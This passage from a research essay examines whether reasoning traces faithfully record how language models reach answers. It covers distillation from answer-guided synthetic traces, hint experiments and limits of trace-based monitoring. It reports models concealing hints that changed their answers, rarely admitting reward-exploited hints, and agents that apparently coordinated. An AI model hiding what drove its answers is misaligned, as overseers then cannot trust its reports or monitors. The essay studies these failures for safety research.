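| 900 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| 1,200 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| 1,600 (final) | 64.6 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

The student trained on the written traces finished 3.7 points ahead on HumanEval+ and 7.1 ahead on MBPP+. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a 3.7-point lead is six problems. On that benchmark, the student trained on the supplied traces led by 10 points at step 600, trailed by 34 at step 1,200, and had nearly caught up by the end. Wang repeated the evaluation at step 1,200 and got the same result, which rules out a scoring error but not an unlucky training run. Each student was trained only once, and a second run could move the low point to a different step.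 The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it appears at every step, though it ranges from 2 to 15 points. Wang also has an interest in a favourable result, since the paper's first page advertises a data service built on the method.

A more basic problem is that the supplied traces may not have been real. Wang calls them Fable 5's "real reasoning trace", but according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, customers get at most a summary of Fable 5's thinking, as with the other Claude models. If the traces came through Anthropic's ordinary service, the experiment compared written traces with summaries. Wang doesn't explain how the people who contributed the sessions obtained the thinking, and says in the same paper that no provider supplies the real trace.

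Written traces would outperform summaries much more easily than they would outperform real thinking. When Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen student on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model whose thinking is hidden, it scored 68.4% on MATH500. Adding the model's reasoning summaries to the training data lowered the score to 19.8%. The score of Wang's student did not drop that sharply, so the supplied text was at least usable. But the better result from written traces is little evidence of how they compare with Fable 5's actual thinking.

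Wang's explanation is that students learn more easily from reasoning in the style of their own model family, but style alone may not be enough. Another student in the same experiment was trained on Qwen3.8-Max's answers and genuine traces, which were in the family's style, but scored only 47.0% on HumanEval+ and 24.6% on MBPP+. Wang attributes the low scores to a weaker teacher. Because the answers changed along with the traces, we can't tell from this result how much style contributed, and Wang acknowledges that the paper's comparisons don't isolate style from other differences.

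### The same model, before and after its answer

In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of summaries by using models whose thinking is public. (This is not the team behind *Purified OPSD*.) They collected responses to maths problems from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo models, and trained small student models on the same responses with different traces. They also gave the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models each question with their own response, but without the original trace, and asked them to write the thinking again.

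The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write traces. Each training example paired an original trace with one that a model had written afterwards for the same question and response, and the training favored the original. The table's last column shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted, and the other columns show accuracy. OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

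| Response and trace | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | OpenBookQA | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original trace | 49.3 | 23.0 | 16.7 | 56.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek, rewritten by DeepSeek | 45.9 | 24.8 | 15.7 | 47.3 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek, trained writer | 57.9 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 50.3 | 9.1 |
| Kimi, original trace | 56.9 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 37.4 | 20.0 |
| Kimi, rewritten by Kimi | 45.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
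| Kimi, trained writer | 53.3 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 43.0 | 12.1 |
| GLM, original trace | 48.4 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 43.6 | 21.9 |
| GLM, rewritten by GLM | 46.4 | 22.4 | 15.2 | 39.0 | 10.4 |
| GLM, trained writer | 52.6 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 39.2 | 11.7 |

Comparing the original traces with the rewritten ones nearly isolates the effect of seeing the response, because the model, question and response are the same in both. Students trained on the originals did better in 9 of the 12 accuracy comparisons and in all three safety comparisons. But the rewriting prompt also asked for a first-person monologue, so the instructions differed too, and each student's score comes from a single run.

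The trained writer's traces reversed the result on maths and graduate-level science, beating the originals in 10 of 12 comparisons on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA across all four model families. On OpenBookQA, each set of traces did better twice. On safety, which the maths scores don't measure, the originals did better three times and tied once.

The GPQA scores call for caution because every student scored below 20%, while guessing among the test's four options would give 25%. Before training, the student had scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, which also has four options. This suggests that it seldom gave an answer in a form the grader could read. Some of the gains on these two tests probably come from learning to finish with a usable answer rather than from better reasoning.

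Shen and colleagues also repeated Zhang and colleagues' method on responses from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, using a smaller writer trained on R1's traces. Its traces gave lower accuracy than the originals in all 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Wang got even worse results from the method, with final scores of 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 6.6% on MBPP+, against 59.2% and 60.1% for TraceForge traces written for the same GPT-6.1 Sol answers. Both re-runs come from researchers presenting a rival method, and neither copies the original set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' most favourable results, the writer was trained on R1 traces and wrote substitutes for other R1 traces, whereas in Shen and colleagues' re-run it wrote for models whose traces it had not been trained on. A writer's success with one model's answers may therefore not carry over to another's.

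Their test of resemblance includes the kind of control that Zhang and colleagues' overlap scores lack. For Kimi, for example, the trained writer produced one trace from Kimi's response to a maths problem and another from a different model's response with the same final answer. A judge model then picked the one more like Kimi's original trace. If the response carried no information about the original trace, the judge would pick the trace written from Kimi's response about 50% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the trace written from the original model's response 57% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 55% to 58% of the time. For MiMo, which the writer had not trained on, the figures were 61% and 58%.

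A response thus contains some clues to the trace before it, but they are weak, and the judges were told to consider phrasing and notation as well as the method of solution. The two judges agreed on only 70% of the comparisons, a kappa of about 0.4. Shen and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the models' reasoning, and they warn that a student's higher accuracy wouldn't show that they had. Even a word-for-word copy of the original trace wouldn't show whether that trace was faithful, meaning that it reported the process that produced the answer.

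## Whether a trace records what produced the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a trace as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning that actually produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a trace may reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect, just as someone who makes an arithmetic slip and writes it down has reported the process accurately. A trace can also be unfaithful even when every step is true, if the model reached the answer another way.

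Some researchers use "faithful" more loosely. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) counts a trace as faithful if a judge model finds that it supports the answer. The teacher model's traces scored about 87% on this measure. But an annotator working toward a given answer will usually write a trace that supports it, so the measure is close to a coherence check.

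### Faithful to what?

Suppose a commercial model wrote the response "2 packs of 6" and its developer kept the thinking hidden. An annotator model then wrote a trace for that response, and a student trained on it. Someone who calls the trace faithful could have any of four things in mind:

- the process by which the response's author, here the commercial model but sometimes a person, arrived at it
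- the hidden trace that the commercial model wrote first
- the annotator's own computation as it wrote the new trace
- the student's computation when it later answers a question itself

The annotator has no access to the author's process. An author could solve an equation, count up from 1 or remember the puzzle, and the response would be the same. A trace about swapping packs matches the author's process only if the author happened to think about swaps. A match is more likely when the problem has one obvious method or the response shows its working, but it is still a coincidence or an inference from the response. The same applies to the hidden trace. In Shen and colleagues' test, responses gave only weak clues to it. Wang doesn't claim to recover the hidden trace, and says TraceForge aims to produce a useful training trace in the style of the student's model family.

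The developer wrote the annotator's prompt, so more is known about the annotator's computation. The 2 came from that prompt, and a faithful account would begin with something like "The response I was given is 2 packs of 6". Developers usually forbid such remarks because a student could not use them. An answer-guided trace therefore tends to omit the main reason for its conclusion. Its other steps may still reflect real work, since the annotator had to find an argument connecting the question to the answer.

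The student, by contrast, writes new traces before it answers. Training it on invented traces doesn't determine whether the new ones will be faithful.

### Why reading cannot settle it

Suppose two people hand in the argument about swaps, word for word the same. One of them solved the pen problem that way, and the other remembered the answer from a puzzle book and then made up the argument to fit. The same text can therefore come from a process that used the argument or from one that didn't, and a marker who sees only the pages can't tell which.

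The two cases needn't be equally common. A marker who knows that one person owned the puzzle book will have a good idea of what happened, but not from reading the page. Likewise, the prompts for ThinkPatterns-21k are better evidence of how GPT-4o reached its conclusions than the traces are. Reading a trace can expose some failures, such as the one where the reasoning supported "airport" and the answer was "train station", but it can't confirm that a good argument is what produced the answer.

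Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, derive the same result for the probabilities of whole datasets. If the trace $c$ carries the reasoning from the instruction $x$ to the response $y$, the probability of seeing all three is

$$P(x, c, y) = P(x)\,P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c).$$

If the model settles on the response first and then writes a trace to justify it, the probability is

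$$P(x, c, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, y).$$

The second formula is the chain rule of probability, so it can describe any set of probabilities. This means that for every process that uses its traces, there is a possible process that doesn't use them but produces the same questions, traces and answers equally often. A filter that keeps traces with correct answers has access only to the questions, traces and answers, so it can't distinguish the two processes.

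Ye and colleagues are only partly right that the two cases are indistinguishable. Observations can count against a trace, though they can't establish that a model used it. The first formula requires that the response depend on the instruction only through the trace. If changing the instruction alters the response while the trace stays the same, the trace can't have carried all the reasoning.

Researchers can distinguish the two processes by replacing the trace with another one, $c'$, and looking at the response. In Ye and colleagues' notation, where "do" marks a change imposed from outside, $P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(c'), x)$ equals $P(y \mid c')$ if the model uses the trace and $P(y \mid x)$ if it does not. In the pen problem, a researcher could change the total for five packs of 4 in the first line to 18 pens. Six pens would then be missing, and three swaps would supply them. A model that follows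 its trace should now answer 3, while one that had already reached its answer should still answer 2. But a model might also answer 2 because it corrected the altered line, so an unchanged answer is ambiguous.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes testing whether the trace determines the answer and whether disturbing the trace changes the answer. A model that writes "Try 2 packs of 6" and then copies the 2 into its response could pass both tests. If the model picked 2 at random, the trace accurately reports what happened. If it worked out the number internally before writing "Try", the trace leaves out the only step that solved the problem. The tests would miss this omission because they check the link from the trace to the answer, and the missing computation happens between the question and the trace.

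### Moving the argument to a new problem

Ye and colleagues' practical method doesn't edit a model's trace and watch its answer. Instead, it tests whether the argument in the trace works on similar problems:

1. A model solves a training question, and turns its reasoning into a short computer program.
2. The researchers find other questions with the same logical structure, normally three.
3. A model puts the new questions' numbers into the program without changing its logic.
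4. For maths, the trace stays in the collection only if the program gives the right answer to all three.

This would separate the two pen traces. The argument about swaps becomes a formula, $(24 - 5 \times 4)/(6 - 4)$, that works for other totals, while the other trace becomes a program with a fixed 2. The test would catch the fixed 2 only if the translation were literal. The translating model might instead repair the trace by turning "Try 2" into a loop that tries every number. Ye and colleagues acknowledge such unflagged repairs but did not measure them.

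With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test kept 57% of maths traces, whereas checking the answer alone kept 93%. The researchers used the surviving traces as worked examples in a prompt, not for fine-tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy was 0.2 points higher than with answer-checked traces, which is within the noise, but on the hardest set of altered problems it rose from 58.1% to 65.3%.

They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient because an annotator that had seen the answer could write the argument about swaps and pass. In the ordinary sense of faithfulness, it isn't strictly necessary either, because an honest report of a lucky guess would fail. The method tests whether a trace contains a procedure that works on other problems, which is useful to know about training data whether or not the annotator used that procedure to reach the answer.

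### When a model needs its written steps

A good reply to the argument from identical texts is that the text can be part of the process that produces the answer. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

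A 2025 study from Anthropic, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, supports the premise that models need their reasoning to reach the answer. It fine-tuned base models to answer maths problems after either an empty trace or a count from 1 to 3,000. Models trained either way did poorly, and the gap between answering with and without reasoning was more than 50 percentage points. Counting gave the model many extra tokens, so the benefit of a real trace must come from its content.

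This is a reason to trust forward traces on hard problems, at least for the steps the model could not have skipped. It doesn't extend to answer-guided traces, because the annotator's task is to explain an answer already in its prompt, even when the problem is from an olympiad. Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, for example, was almost always right once it could see the full solution, and removing half its steps would probably have made little difference to its final answer.

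An annotator that sees the answer might still work through the problem, as Kim and colleagues' model seems to have done when it saw only a short write-up. But the difficulty of the question is no longer evidence that the annotator had to do so.

### What reasoning models leave out of their own traces

Even forward traces by reasoning models omit things that affected the answer. In the standard test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward one option, keep the cases where the model switches to that option, and check whether the hint appears in the trace as a reason for the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with models that predate today's reasoning models.

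In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

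*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and reports a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. The table also gives results from a second method, which looked for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

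| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

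The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor hint. The phrase search counts a mention of the professor as acknowledgement, even if the trace doesn't say that the professor's view decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These rates are therefore poor estimates of how faithful a model is in general, but both studies show that models often leave out a known influence.

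Young also compared the traces with the final responses. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the responses did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. An annotator working only from those responses would usually have no sign that the hint had mattered, even where the original trace included one.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for unfaithful traces without them, using pairs of yes-or-no questions that can't both have the same answer. A model that answers both the same way, with a different argument for each, is probably fitting its arguments to an answer it was already likely to give. The rate of such answers was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The test detects only this kind of failure, so the low rate for Claude doesn't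 mean its traces were almost always faithful. The same model left most of the hints it used unmentioned in the study with planted hints.

A trace can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two often differed. In the most common mismatch, the trace contained further reasoning after the model had settled.

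The text of a trace can still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the thinking of three reasoning models and sampled 45,000 responses to 50 questions to see whether an expected item disappeared from the answer. The hints changed the answers, and the models didn't disclose this.

### Whether a trained student uses its trace

A student could learn to depend on its trace even if an annotator invented every trace it was trained on. In training, the response always follows a trace that leads to it, so the easiest way to predict "2 packs of 6" is to copy it from the sentence before. A student that learns to do this bases its answer on the trace it has just written.

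Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found this kind of dependence in three students that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The researchers asked each model for an answer before and after it reasoned, on tests of common sense, analytical reasoning and science. The students changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The students also started out less certain. Because they had learned always to reason before answering, forcing an immediate answer may have handicapped them and inflated the difference.

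An answer can depend on a trace that isn't faithful. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted hints, some student models wrote traces that never acknowledged the hint, yet their confidence in the hinted option rose as the trace went on. The hint apparently shaped the steps, which then moved the answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning were highly confident in the hinted option from the start and stayed that way, even when the trace openly acknowledged the hint, so a trace can also explain an answer without influencing it.

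In a medical study, the answer also came to depend more on the trace after fine-tuning, while the trace became less accurate. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. They then cut the student's traces off after each step and asked for an answer. Before any reasoning, the probability of the answer was 0.64, down from 0.75 before fine-tuning, and the answer settled slightly later. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the student picks an answer first and then adds reasoning to it. The result rules out the extreme version of that idea, but the answer still settled before the second step on average, in traces of about seven steps, so much of the text came after the answer had settled.

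Training raised the student's accuracy, measured by a vote over 64 attempts, from 74.7% to 84.4%. It also raised the share of steps that a judge model marked as factually wrong from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing their source marked 27.4% of the student's steps wrong before training and 40.7% after, compared with only 2.4% of the teacher's. The student had learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. But Mistral-7B, which was weaker to begin with, improved in both its answers and its steps.

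Other experiments changed the training traces to find out which of their features students rely on. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* tested for a hidden code, in which a model might store information in its choice of bullet points or wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the base model was then fine-tuned on the paraphrases. The resulting model's accuracy was within about 1.4 points of that of a model trained on the originals. If the students had relied on a code that depended on exact wording, paraphrasing should have reduced accuracy more, so they were probably relying on the ideas in the text.

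Paraphrasing a model's thoughts while it is answering would be a more direct test, but the results were hard to interpret because telling the model to put its thoughts in separate blocks lowered accuracy by 7 points even without paraphrasing.

Training text can also help a student model when no reader could follow it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Training problems needed at most 15 operations. Some students learned from traces whose opening sentences had their tokens shuffled, and others from traces that belonged to different problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

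| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Student models trained on other problems' traces did slightly worse than those trained on no traces. They evidently wrote irrelevant text and answered the easier questions without using it. (In the maze experiments, students trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on none.) The students trained on scrambled openings never wrote a valid trace but did far better than students without traces, so the text helped them in a way that a reader could not have worked out from it.

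The students trained only on valid traces are more worrying because their errors are harder for a reader to spot. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of those traces had no visible fault in form or arithmetic. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step, which a reader would notice only by comparing that step with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured validity, not faithfulness. An invalid trace might accurately record faulty reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

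There is also some evidence that student models attend to the same parts of a trace as their teachers. After *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on a reasoning model's traces, the two models' attention was more concentrated on the same sentences than before. Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer, and the test used the teacher's traces instead of the student's own.

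These students learned from forward traces, program-written traces or deliberately damaged ones, so the experiments don't show whether answer-guided traces make a student less faithful. To test this directly, researchers could train two students on the same questions and responses, one with forward traces and one with answer-guided traces. They could then alter a number in the middle of each student's trace and compare how often the answer follows the altered number. They could also plant hints in the questions and compare how often each student's trace mentions them. After learning from thousands of traces that leave out where their answers came from, the second student might leave out its own sources more often, but this is only a conjecture.

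### Reading a student's traces for oversight

People increasingly read traces to find out what an AI system is doing and why. Puduppully and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation in which METR, an AI evaluation group, examined the raw thinking of a large group of interacting agents and reported that the agents had coordinated. A trace that contains a harmful plan is a reason to look closer, even if the trace is incomplete. A harmless-looking trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the hint experiments show that traces can omit an important influence.

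A student's trace can also look more deliberate than the process behind it. In Puduppully and colleagues' training problems, the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, and the traces computed only what was needed to reach it, which looks like planning. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correctly solved problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more distractions. Almost all the extra steps led toward the quantity that the original question had asked for. The apparent planning was therefore partly a pattern in the training data, but that pattern doesn't explain all of it, because most traces still contained no unnecessary steps.

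Expressions of doubt raise the same problem. A reader may take "wait" as a sign that the model has noticed something wrong. This reading has some basis in a reasoning model's own traces, where the word can reflect something about the model's state. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's internal activity that make "wait" more or less likely. Altering these features led to different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again, expressing uncertainty or double-checking.

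Even there, "wait" doesn't reliably show that the answer is still open. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before a jump in the probability of the answer, when the model is still reconsidering, from uses after the jump, when the model is reviewing what it has found. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared how sentences opened before and after three models had committed to an answer, and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after.

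Models also differ greatly in how often they use doubt words such as "wait". According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), over 95% of traces from Qwen 3.5 models contain "wait", compared with 17.6% for Mistral 4 Small and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google provides summaries instead of raw thinking, which may partly explain the Gemini figure. A count of doubt words is therefore informative only when compared with the same model's usual rate.

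Staged hesitation weakens the signal further. A student trained on many traces like the safari monologue, with its requested "No, no", learns to write such phrases where nothing was in doubt. A student's "wait" can still prompt a useful check, even when no doubt came before it. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that some models challenged false statements more often when "Wait a minute" was put at the start of their responses.

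The paraphrasing study contains an example of a phrase losing its meaning. Claude had correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2, and continued, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase replaced "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong." A student trained on such paraphrases then gave the correct cosine and sine of the same angle, but wrote "This is wrong. Let's try something different" after them, which anyone monitoring it for admitted errors would have mistaken for one.

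The opposite failure occurred in the medical study, where the rate of wrong steps rose by about 20 points after training while Jiang and colleagues' measure of hedging barely moved, from 0.40 to 0.42. Within a trace, hedged steps were still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than the others, nearly the same difference as before training. The student's hedging still showed which steps were more likely to be wrong, but it no longer reflected how often steps were wrong overall. The student had learned from ordinary teacher traces. If an annotator had been asked to scatter expressions of doubt through the training data, even the comparison between steps might have become unreliable.

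Some automatic monitors look for the same words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where reasoning models get "wait", compares several, including one that scores a trace by its ratio of hedging phrases to checking phrases. A monitor calibrated on a teacher could misjudge a student that has learned the teacher's phrases without learning when the teacher used them. Its developers would need to recalibrate it on the student's own traces, using problems where they can check independently whether the student was wrong.
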